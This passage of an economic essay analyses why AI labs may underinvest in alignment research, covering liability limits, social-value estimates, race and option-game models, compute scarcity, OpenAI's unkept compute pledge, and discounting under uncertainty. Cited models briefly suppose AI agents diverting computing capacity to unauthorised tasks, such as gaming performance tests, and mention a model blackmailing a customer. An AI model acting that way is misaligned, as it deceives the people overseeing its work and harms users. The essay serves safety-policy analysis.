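If a lab had to pay for all the harm its models caused, it would in principle have the right incentive to prevent that harm. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, since a court's judgment is worth little against someone who cannot pay.

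Suppose a lab has assets of $50 billion, and there is a 1% chance that one of its models will cause an accident. Alignment research costing $1 billion would reduce the chance to 0.5%. The value of the research depends on how bad the accident would be.

| Harm from the accident | Benefit to everyone | Benefit to the lab | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $250 million | $250 million | 100% |
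| $250 billion | $1.25 billion | $250 million | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $250 million | 5% |

The lab refuses the research in all three cases. It does so rightly in the first, because the research costs more than it is worth to anyone. In the other two, the research would leave society better off. Once the harm from an accident exceeds the lab's assets, any further harm makes preventing it more valuable to society but not to the lab.

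The table assumes that a court makes the lab pay as much as the lab can afford. If victims cannot trace the harm to the lab, the capture share is lower still. The share is higher if an accident too small to bankrupt the lab would also drive away customers.

Liability insurance could restore some of the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the whole harm would want to charge a careful lab less, so the lab would save money by doing alignment research. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy full cover, since most of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne itself. The government could make insurance compulsory, but labs might not be able to buy enough. In its October 2026 prospectus for a planned public share sale, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI accident could exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate"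 (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Arrow's example was fire insurance, which gives the owner of a building less reason to prevent fires. Insurers respond by limiting the payout to the value of the insured property, or by leaving part of the loss with the customer. An AI insurer would face the same problem unless it could check how much alignment work a lab had done and how good it was.

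### What reducing the risk is worth to everyone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much society should be willing to spend to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. He starts with the value that US government agencies place on preventing one death when they decide on safety rules, which is about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, this could justify spending 5 to 10% of income every year until then, provided the money eliminated the risk.

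Since the money might not do so, the amount worth spending also depends on how well it works. Jones models a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period. At the best level of spending:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. Jones starts with deliberately low figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life. The last figure values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three figures gives 1.8%.

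This shortcut treats the effectiveness and the risk as fixed, although both change as spending rises. The full model therefore specifies how the risk falls:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In this formula, x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that money can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes that fraction. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and some risk may remain no matter how much people spend.

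In the main case, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and half of it can be removed. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones discounts the future at about 1% a year and gives no weight to people not yet born. With these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk from a range of 0 to 2% and the removable fraction from 0 to 100%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $850 per American, was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP.

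These percentages depend on assumptions about effectiveness for which Jones has no direct evidence. The runs assume that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. The 65% is therefore the share of assumed cases in which the spending is worthwhile, not a measured probability that alignment research is worth funding.

By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about $3 worth of safety. If money were five times less effective, the same dollar would buy 60 cents' worth, and it would be best to spend nothing. The same would be true if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. In both cases the social return would be too low, so a lab that declined to spend would not be under-investing.

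Discounting the ten-year wait at 10% a year instead of 1% would reduce the $3 to about $1.30, but the first dollar would still pass the social test.

Almost none of this benefit goes to a lab. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and each of them, like everyone else, values the removal of a 1% risk at $100,000. Removing it is worth $500 million to them and $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States, so the employees' share is about 0.0015%. Staff who fear for their own lives have a reason to care about alignment, but that financial motive is tiny compared with the benefit to everyone else.

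Jones does not model the labs' decisions, though he writes that their actions have "clearly huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. His model covers every way of reducing extinction risk from AI, including defences against people who misuse it, so the spending it implies is for more than alignment research.

### A common risk that each firm takes as given

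Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models how firms behave when their AI systems endanger one another in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it from useful work to a task the owner did not authorize. For example, an agent might work on passing a performance test without producing the software the test was meant to check. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the greater the chance of a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output.

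Each owner knows that its own agent will divert some capacity and that a common loss would hurt. But its firm is so small that its decisions barely change the chance of a common loss, so the owner treats that chance as given. In effect, the owner's capture share for reducing the common risk is zero.

As a result, firms in the basic version of the model buy too much AI capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit costs 0.200 in units of human welfare but benefits society by only 0.141. Welfare would be highest with 14% less capacity.

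Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for work it hasn't done. This is the closest the model comes to alignment research. If all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work. Firms then compete for the workers needed alongside the agents, which raises wages. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents go back to diverting some of the capacity. Owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, but could buy too much or too little if there were.

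If firms together shift a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification, the better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while agents divert less. The chance of a common loss falls, and everyone is better off. Pinter's result is therefore about the balance between the two kinds of spending, as the French study is about the balance between basic and applied research.

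Pinter also describes a version in which firms have too little capacity in one sector, rather than too much. The economy has two sectors, software and devices, and the shortfall is in devices. More AI capacity for making devices makes software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises, agents in the software sector return to useful work, and total diversion falls.

The size of the ignored harm is also unclear. Pinter prompted four language models for realistic figures for a group of software firms. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3% a year. Language models' estimates are weak evidence, and some of their more pessimistic scenarios imply a far higher risk.

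The assumption that each firm is tiny does not fit the largest AI labs. A lab that supplies a quarter of the market has a noticeable effect on the common risk and would bear a noticeable part of the loss, so its capture share is well above zero.

### Why labs publish safety research

Labs publish some of their alignment research by choice, as Anthropic did with the code from its two experiments with automated researchers. Although spillovers can be a loss to a lab, it may gain by helping its rivals avoid accidents that could hurt it too. A customer whose model cannot do a task tries another company's model, but a customer who is blackmailed by a model may lose confidence in AI altogether, because such failures are too rare for a competitor to show easily that its own model is safer.

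If this is right, some of the benefit that spills over to competitors returns to the lab that funded the research. But a decision to publish does not show that the capture share is high, because publishing research can benefit a lab even if funding it would not have. Suppose that the alignment project in the example produces a benefit of $150 million if the lab keeps the results secret, of which the lab receives $80 million. If the lab publishes them, the total benefit rises to $400 million. The lab loses some of its advantage over competitors but gains more from the lower risk of an industry scandal, so it receives $120 million.

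A lab that has already done the research will publish it, because doing so leaves the lab $40 million better off. Its capture share falls from 53% to 30% because publication increases the benefit to others proportionally more than its own. A lab that has not started the research would still decline to do it, because publication raises the project's MEC only from minus 2.8% to 2.3%, which is less than any lab is likely to require. For the project to meet a required return of 10%, the lab would have to receive about $214 million.

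Each lab would also prefer its competitors to pay. Suppose that four equal labs together receive 60% of the $400 million, or $60 million each. None would fund the $100 million project alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $25 million to receive $60 million, an MEC of 11.6%, which is above the 10% threshold. Arrow similarly proposed a larger role for research institutes financed by industries, governments and private donors.

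Such an arrangement would deal with knowledge that spreads between labs, but not with harm to the public. A lab cannot lose more than it is worth, which limits its interest in preventing any accident, whether its own or a rival's. The capture share may therefore be moderate for research on scandals that would damage the whole industry, but it should be very low for research on catastrophes that would cost far more than all the labs are worth.

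## The view that competition for computing power crowds it out

Keynes's rule tests one project at a time. A firm that can borrow freely can fund every project that passes. An AI lab may not be able to, because it has a limited number of chips and researchers, and only so many weeks before a competitor releases a better model. An alignment project can pass Keynes's test and still be rejected in favor of a capability project that needs the same chips. The alignment project's cost to the lab is the profit from the best other use of those chips, which may be far more than the interest on the money spent.

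This could explain under-investment even at a lab that requires a modest return and expects to keep the whole benefit of its research.

### Ranking projects by percentage return

Suppose a lab would keep all the returns from either of the two $100 million projects compared earlier but has enough chips for only one. The quicker project, here a capability project, pays $150 million after one year (an MEC of 50%). The alignment project pays $400 million in year 8 (an MEC of 18.9%).

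| Discount rate | NPV of the capability project | NPV of the alignment project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.9 million | $170.7 million |
| 10% | $36.4 million | $86.6 million |
| 15% | $30.4 million | $30.8 million |
| 20% | $25.0 million | −$7.0 million |

The capability project has the higher MEC, but the alignment project has the higher NPV at any discount rate below about 15%. Fisher called this threshold the rate of return over cost. A lab that switches from the capability project to the alignment project gives up $150 million in year 1 and receives $400 million in year 8, a return of 15.0% a year. A lab that requires a lower return than that gains from the switch, even though the capability project has an MEC of 50%.

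Fisher's measure differs from Keynes's because only Fisher's compares two options, although Keynes thought they were the same. The economist Armen Alchian (1955) pointed out the difference in *The Rate of Interest, Fisher's Rate of Return over Costs and Keynes' Internal Rate of Return*. The two measures lead to the same decision if the alternative is to lend the money at interest, but they can disagree if it is another project.

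Jack Hirshleifer explained in *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision* (1958) that a firm able to borrow and lend freely at one market rate should choose the project with the higher NPV at that rate, regardless of when its owners want their money. At 5%, a lab that chose the alignment project could borrow $270.7 million today against the return, compared with $142.9 million for the capability project. The MEC misleads here because the capability project's 50% return lasts only a year. Hirshleifer also found that if a firm cannot borrow freely, the right discount rate depends on its own remaining opportunities, so managers cannot just use the market rate.

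### Projects that a lab can repeat

Those opportunities can reverse the ranking. If the lab can put all its proceeds into a similar capability project every year and earn 50% each time, its $100 million grows to $2.56 billion by year 8. The alignment project pays $400 million then, so the capability projects are worth more at any discount rate. They are still worth more if the lab can invest only $100 million a year and takes out the other $50 million as profit, because it then receives $500 million over the eight years, most of it before year 8.

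Keynes expected returns to fall as investment grows, so eight years at 50% is unlikely. Suppose the lab earns 50% in the first year, then 30%, 20% and 10%, and 5% in each of the last four years. Its $100 million then grows to only $313 million, and the alignment project is the better choice. As before, the capability project is the better choice only if the lab can earn more than 15% a year on its $150 million over the following seven years, which a lab in the middle of an AI boom could easily expect to do.

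### What scarce chips are worth

A lab has to choose between projects only if it cannot get more chips at the market price when it needs them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites evidence of such a shortage. In a securities filing, Anthropic described its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use, and said that demand for it has historically exceeded supply.

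When chips are scarce, it makes sense to rank projects by NPV per chip. Suppose the lab already owns the chips, and the $100 million cost of each project covers everything else. The alignment project needs 10,000 chips for a year and the capability project needs 2,000. At a discount rate of 10%, the alignment project has an NPV of $8.7 million per thousand chips and the capability project $18.2 million. If the lab has 10,000 free chips and five such capability projects, it can use the chips for those, with a total NPV of $182 million, or for the alignment project, with an NPV of $87 million.

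A lab could account for this by charging each project for the chips it uses. At $18.2 million per thousand chips, the cost of the alignment project rises from $100 million to $282 million, and its MEC falls from 18.9% to 4.5%. The explanation then fits Keynes's rule, because the supply price includes the profit the chips would have earned elsewhere.

Alignment research that uses few chips does well in this ranking. Anthropic's nine copies of Claude did their five days of research for about $18,000, which is far too little for a shortage of chips to be the obstacle. Chips matter more for work such as Anthropic's follow-up trial, which used the company's production training system.

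### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

In 2023 OpenAI tried to protect some alignment research from this competition. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over the next four years. The computing power was meant for a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike.

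The pledge's terms were vague. Quartz reported that, according to one person, OpenAI never established whether the team would get "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". The pledge was also for a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which would become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

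In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total allocation never came close to 20%. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

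By the time these accounts appeared, the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had both resigned, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Fortune (2024) reported that more of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, including its cofounder John Schulman.

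The refusals fit this explanation better than a high hurdle rate. OpenAI had already approved the research and set up a team for it, but the team could not get chips. However, the accounts come mostly from unnamed people and do not establish what OpenAI used the chips for instead or what it expected to earn from them. A company that expected little benefit for itself from the research would also have refused the request.

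OpenAI still does alignment research, including work on training models for beneficial traits, and it now also spends a good deal of computing power on safety monitoring. When it paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, the company said that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes alignment tests and close monitoring of models that its staff use internally. The monitoring does not fulfil the 2023 pledge, since watching present models is different from learning how to align later ones. But it is evidence that OpenAI will give up a lot of computing power when it considers a danger immediate.

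### Speed and the number of competitors

A capability project can be worth much more to a lab than the sales it brings in if it helps the lab reach a large prize before its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk that AGI causes an existential catastrophe ("doom") but slows the firm down.

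This comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed. When more firms divide them, each devotes a larger part of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom once it arrives is higher.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda said they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

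Keynes's rule would reject an investment with a negative expected return. The rule assumes that a firm can decline a project and put its money somewhere safe, but a firm competing for computing power has no safe alternative.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, but above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase it. A shortage of chips therefore hinders safety only when there are few firms.

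Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that extra competitors have the opposite effect. In the model, players choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful and more dangerous, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. With N players, the benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The benefit shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many rivals. A two-player rivalry is therefore the most dangerous case, provided the players value the prize much less than they fear the catastrophe.

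Restrictions carry no direct penalty in this model, and the players have no pool of resources to divide. So the claim that more competitors mean less safety depends partly on how a new competitor affects everyone else's resources.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops the fixed pool, so that each lab keeps its own computing power when another lab joins. Gan calculates how much safer one extra month must make the industry before a lab will accept the delay. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. For a racing lab, the required reduction per month is

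Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is 8.3 percentage points. If the labs chose a common pace to maximize joint profit, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

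Most of the difference comes from the contest, which adds 7.5 points. Another 0.5 points come from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates. Discounting adds the remaining 0.25 points, but it would matter more if the labs required a high return. At a discount rate of 2% a month, or 24% a year, a racing lab would require a reduction of 13.5 points, and labs acting together would require 2.

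Gan chose the strength of the contest, κ, rather than measuring it. The chosen value makes racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, in a scenario where racing at that speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The calculation mainly helps separate the motives and shows little about how strong those motives are at real labs.

The required reduction rises from 5.0 points with two labs to 10.6 with four, so competition can favour speed even without a fixed pool. This assumes that, at any given pace, the labs' combined danger is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then declines.

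The models also differ on whether one cautious lab can lead its competitors to slow down. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down too if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach. In the main version of Gan's model, competitors do not react to a small slowdown by one lab, and they only partly match a large one.

### Tan's option game

Even a much larger catastrophe may not slow a race down if it would hurt every competitor equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025, revised May 2026) shows this with a game about when to deploy AGI. The game uses real options theory, which treats the chance to invest later as something valuable that a firm gives up when it acts. The two players are sovereign powers, such as the United States and China, but Tan expects the result to hold for more players.

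The player who deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs an amount I. The system is aligned with probability p. If it is aligned, it is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value. If it is misaligned, each player loses D.

Leader's payoff = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower's payoff = SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)p), however large D is.

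Suppose AGI is worth $30 billion, all of which goes to the leader. Deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion. The leader can then expect to lose $6 billion and the follower $20 billion, so leading is better by $14 billion. If a catastrophe would instead cost each player $1 trillion, the leader can expect to lose $186 billion and the follower $200 billion, so leading is still better by $14 billion.

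In this example, a player prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion. The leader makes an expected profit only above $37.5 billion, and the two players together gain only above $62.5 billion. Tan calls the range between $12.5 billion and $37.5 billion the "suicide region", because players there deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region by raising the upper limit but not the lower one.

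A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to deploy quickly. If the player in the example thinks its rival's system would have only a 70% chance of being aligned, deploying first saves it an expected $10 billion in catastrophe losses. That equals the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy no matter how little AGI was worth. The size of the catastrophe now affects the decision, and a larger one favors faster deployment.

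All of this depends on each player expecting the other to deploy. If each could be sure that the other would wait, both would break even instead of losing $6 billion. Tan contrasts the game with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race before the race begins. In that study, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first.

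Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is a private liability for the leader alone, secured by money that the leader deposits before deploying and forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The follower does not bear this loss, so it does not cancel out when the two payoffs are compared. Tan finds that a liability of 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, would raise the threshold for deployment to the level at which the players jointly gain. In the example, a liability of $200 billion would raise it to $62.5 billion. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit that much, but a deposit of $50 billion would still raise the threshold from $12.5 billion to $25 billion.

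The other proposal is for the winner to share the prize. The share that raises the threshold to the same $62.5 billion is

S* = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D)

which is 40% in the example. The worse the catastrophe, the closer this share has to be to half.

A catastrophe can still deter deployment if the firm that causes it bears more of the cost. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each of which is liable for part of the harm if it deploys an unsafe system but can withdraw the system later. When the risk is fairly low, competition can make both firms deploy too early. At a higher risk, they may deploy too little, because each waits to learn from the other's experience. When the risk is high enough, neither deploys early. Tan's result therefore applies to harm that strikes everyone alike and is weaker for accidents whose cost falls mainly on the company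 responsible.

It also explains early deployment better than it explains small research budgets. In Tan's game, the chance of alignment depends on how long the players do safety research before deploying, and they do not choose how much to spend on it. If the leader in the example could raise that chance from 80% to 81% without any delay, the improvement would be worth $1.3 billion to it. Of this, $0.3 billion would come from the better chance of a working system and $1 billion from the lower risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe does not affect the choice between leading and following, but it still makes alignment research valuable to the leader. The race gives a player a reason to refuse such research only if the research delays its deployment.

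### Whether safety and speed are rivals

Some alignment research does not slow a lab down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback improved both the labs' products and their models' behaviour, and Trout observes that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. A race can therefore produce too much or too little safety research, depending on how the returns to safety research compare with those to other research. The assumption that safety work slows a lab down is most realistic for research on later systems, which does little to improve the next product.

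Most labs could also expand safety research without taking chips from capability research, because they could take them from serving customers instead. In the main scenario of Gan's study of how a lab allocates its computing power, capability research receives 50%, customers 45% and safety research 5%. The study covers the period in which AI progresses from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing the best human experts. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received over that period, and the lab used the chips for safety research, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, without delaying any advance in capability. If the chance had started at 25%, it would fall to 14%. These reductions depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, but the lab could take the chips from customers whether or not those assumptions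 hold.

In Gan's study, a regulator makes this choice. A lab that made it alone would lose revenue, because the alignment project would compete for chips with paying customers rather than with capability research. That loss may be smaller than the loss from falling behind in a race, but the lab still has to bear it.

A rule on safety spending would not necessarily slow the race either. In Gan's racing model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% leads the labs to increase their capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, taking all of the increase from customers. The chance of a catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%. The model probably exaggerates how willing labs would be to take computing power from customers, because it does not count customers' payments towards the labs' goals.

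The supply of chips is fixed only for a while. Suppose the lab in the earlier example could rent another 10,000 chips for a year for $50 million. The alignment project would then cost $150 million and have an MEC of 13.0%, so a lab that required 10% would fund it alongside the five capability projects. If many labs order chips at once, the price rises, as Keynes expected for any capital asset, and fewer alignment projects meet the required return. But the lab can again decide on each project by checking whether its MEC meets that return at the market price of chips. A chip shortage can therefore explain a delay of a year or two in alignment research better than it can explain lasting neglect.

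Researchers with the right skills may stay scarce for longer than computing power does, and no lab can buy more time. If a lab must finish alignment research on a new model before releasing it, that work may delay the release no matter how many chips the lab owns.

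## The view that the returns cannot be calculated

A lab can apply Keynes's rule only if it can estimate what a project will bring in. A lab considering research on a kind of model that does not yet exist has very little on which to base an estimate such as $400 million in year 8. Keynes devoted chapter 12 of *The General Theory* to this problem and concluded that decisions about the future cannot rest on strict calculation, because the information needed for it does not exist. If he was right, alignment budgets may depend more on confidence, habit and enthusiasm than on a comparison of two rates.

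Even when a lab knows the probabilities, the returns are still uncertain. If it judges every project by a single hurdle rate, it can undervalue research that pays off in bad times and research that it could try out cheaply before committing to it.

### Confidence and convention

Keynes wrote that what we know about the yield of a railway, a copper mine or an Atlantic liner ten years ahead "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing", and that even five years can be too far. Investors therefore rely on the facts they are fairly sure of, even when vaguer facts matter more. They assume the present situation will continue unless they have a specific reason to expect a change. Keynes called this a convention, because people follow it without really believing it. A lab that followed it would plan around failures it has already seen, such as sycophancy, and give little weight to failures that no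 model has shown.

Keynes thought that treating every possibility as equally likely when there is no information about them led to absurdities. Suppose a lab can spend $100 million on a project whose method will be worth $400 million to it in year 8 if the method is useful, and it has no idea whether the method will be. If the lab gives "useful" and "useless" equal chances, the project's NPV at 10% is minus $7 million. But the lab could also list three possibilities: the method is useful against deception, useful only against other failures, or useless. If it gives each of these a one-in-three chance, the NPV is $24 million. The lab would therefore reject the project using the first list and fund it using the second, even though it has the same information in both cases.

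Investors also differ in how far they trust their forecasts. Keynes used the term "state of confidence" for how likely people think it is that their best forecast will turn out quite wrong. Two labs could both forecast $400 million from a project, but the lab that trusts its forecast less could turn the project down while the other funds it. Keynes insisted that confidence is one of the main things that determine the MEC, not a separate influence on investment. When managers report that a project's expected return is too low, the figure may therefore mostly reflect their doubts about the forecast.

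### Animal spirits and share prices

Keynes thought most decisions with long-term consequences come from "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to act instead of doing nothing. In his view, business ventures are based on exact calculation only a little more than an expedition to the South Pole is, even when a prospectus gives forecasts. If optimism faltered and left businesspeople with nothing but calculation, he expected enterprise to "fade and die".

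At an AI lab, animal spirits could favour either capability research or alignment research. The urge to build something impressive probably favours capability research, but people who start a lab because they fear what AI could do may fund alignment research that no forecast would justify. Animal spirits can explain why labs fund very uncertain research at all, but they explain a shortage of alignment research only if the people who run the labs are less enthusiastic about it than about capability research.

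Investors' short horizons give a clearer prediction. Keynes observed that professional investors spend most of their effort guessing what the market will think in three months or a year, rather than what an investment will earn over its life. It makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. He compared this to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. Whoever comes closest to the average choice wins, so each competitor tries to guess what the others will pick.

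Investors like these would reward a lab for an immediately visible capability result, such as a new model with record test scores, but would have little reason to reward a finding about how to supervise models that are still years away. Keynes added that a company may spend an apparently extravagant sum on a new project if it can immediately sell shares in the project at a profit. In his terms, a high share price raises the MEC of that kind of investment.

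This pressure is weaker at a private lab, whose shares do not trade every day, though it still has to impress investors each time it raises money. The pressure could also reverse after a widely reported accident, when the market might favour whichever lab seemed most careful.

Waves of optimism can also distort the comparison. In his chapter on the trade cycle, Keynes described a boom as a time when people make investments that will yield 2% in the belief that they will yield 6%. Once disillusioned, they expect the same investments to yield less than nothing. During an AI boom, a lab might reject an alignment project that would return 5% in favor of a capability project that it expects to return 6% but that will return only 2%.

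### How firms can use rough guesses

On this view, the marginal efficiency of capital for alignment research is a judgement. Managers who dislike a project can choose a forecast that puts its return below the hurdle rate. When they do, the low return does not explain why they rejected the project, because their dislike of it determined the forecast.

But firms still rank their guesses, and Keynes expected them to. He wrote that people choose between alternatives as best they can, "calculating where we can", and warned against concluding that everything depends on irrational psychology. He thought the interest rate still had a great, though not decisive, influence on investment in normal times.

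Even when a lab can only roughly estimate a project's returns, the rate of return it requires can determine whether it invests. Suppose a lab thinks a $100 million project will bring in between $200 million and $500 million in year 8. If it requires a 5% annual return, it needs only $148 million, so it will accept the project whichever figure in that range it believes. If it requires 25%, it needs $596 million and will refuse. If it requires 15%, it needs $306 million, and the decision depends on the managers' judgement of where in the range the return will fall.

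The required return explains less about a lab's decision to invest when plausible guesses about the payoff vary widely. A lab can probably estimate within a fairly narrow range what it would gain from making next month's model less sycophantic. For research on systems that might exist in ten years, plausible guesses might run from nothing to several billion dollars, and few required returns would then determine whether the research was worth funding. However, Gormsen and Huber found that companies with higher hurdle rates invest less, which would be surprising if managers always decided first and calculated afterwards.

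Keynes also accepted that ignorance of the distant future matters little for many investments, because compound interest and obsolescence leave most of their value in the first few years. This reasoning does not apply to research whose returns all lie in the distant future. He noted that public authorities sometimes invest on a general presumption that a project will benefit society, without checking that its expected yield matches the interest rate. A lab that has to answer to shareholders has less freedom to invest this way.

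### Research that pays off in bad times

Even a lab that knows the probabilities has to choose a discount rate, and the right rate depends on the economic conditions in which a project pays off. Money is worth more to investors when they are already poorer than it is in a boom. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, gives examples of projects that pay off in bad times: earthquake-resistant construction, extra capacity to treat patients in a pandemic, and a strategic petroleum reserve. An organization that discounts everything at one rate ignores the value of such projects as insurance.

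Suppose next year has a 10% chance of being bad and a 90% chance of being good, and the safe interest rate is 5%. A bond that pays $100 either way costs $95.2 today. This bond can be divided into two assets. The insurance asset pays $100 only if the year is bad, and the boom asset pays $100 only if it is good. Owning both is equivalent to owning the bond, so the two prices must add up to $95.2.

If investors cared only about averages, the insurance asset would make up 10% of that total, or $9.5. But investors have less money in a bad year and value each dollar more, so they will pay more than that. Suppose the insurance asset makes up 20% of the total. This 20% is the market weight of the bad state, which finance textbooks call its risk-neutral probability. The prices are then

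Insurance asset = 0.20 × 100/1.05 = $19.0

Boom asset = 0.80 × 100/1.05 = $76.2

The boom asset pays $90 on average and costs $76.2, so its expected return is 18.1%. The insurance asset pays $10 on average and costs $19.0, so its expected return is minus 47.5%. Investors accept the expected loss for the same reason homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

Suppose a lab's existing business earns its money in good years, and its investors require a return of 18.1%. If the lab uses that rate as the hurdle for all its projects, it will value the insurance asset at 10/1.181, or $8.5, less than half its true value.

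| Discount rate | Value of the insurance asset | Value of the boom asset |
|---|---|---|
| 18.1% for both | $8.5 | $76.2 |
| 5% for both | $9.5 | $85.7 |
| The right rate for each | $19.0 | $76.2 |

Lowering the single rate to 5% adds only $1 to the value of the insurance asset, and the lab now overvalues the boom asset by $9.5. Suppose a research project has the same payoffs as the insurance asset and costs $12. Its true NPV is $7, but its MEC is minus 17%, so a lab with any positive hurdle rate would refuse it.

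The standard solution is to give each project its own rate:

Project's rate = safe rate + beta × market risk premium

The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect for bearing the risk of the market. Beta measures how strongly the project's return moves with the market's. Suppose the market pays $100 in the good state and $50 in the bad one. With the prices above, its expected return is 10.8%, a premium of 5.83 points over the risk-free rate of 5%. The boom asset has a beta of 2.25, so its expected return is 5 + 2.25 × 5.83, or 18.1%. The insurance asset has a beta of minus 9, so its expected return is minus 47.5%. Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2025), in *Stress discounting*, explore an equivalent method that values a project separately in each state of the economy, much as the example does.

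*Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting* (McDonald, 1998) cites a 1987 survey by Lawrence Summers in which 94% of the firms that responded discounted all cash flows at the same rate, regardless of risk. In Gollier's model of an economy with many kinds of project, an investor who is alone in using the average cost of capital for every project loses the equivalent of 27% of their wealth. If all investors do this, the loss is about 15%. These figures describe a simplified economy with occasional disasters, so they don't measure what an AI lab loses, but they suggest that the mistake can be expensive.

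One practical reason to keep a single rate is that interested parties can influence the assumptions about risk behind separate rates. Norway used different rates for different public projects from 1997 to 2012, and an official report then recommended going back to one rate, partly for this reason. A lab would have the same problem if every team could describe its own work as insurance.

#### Whether alignment research acts as insurance

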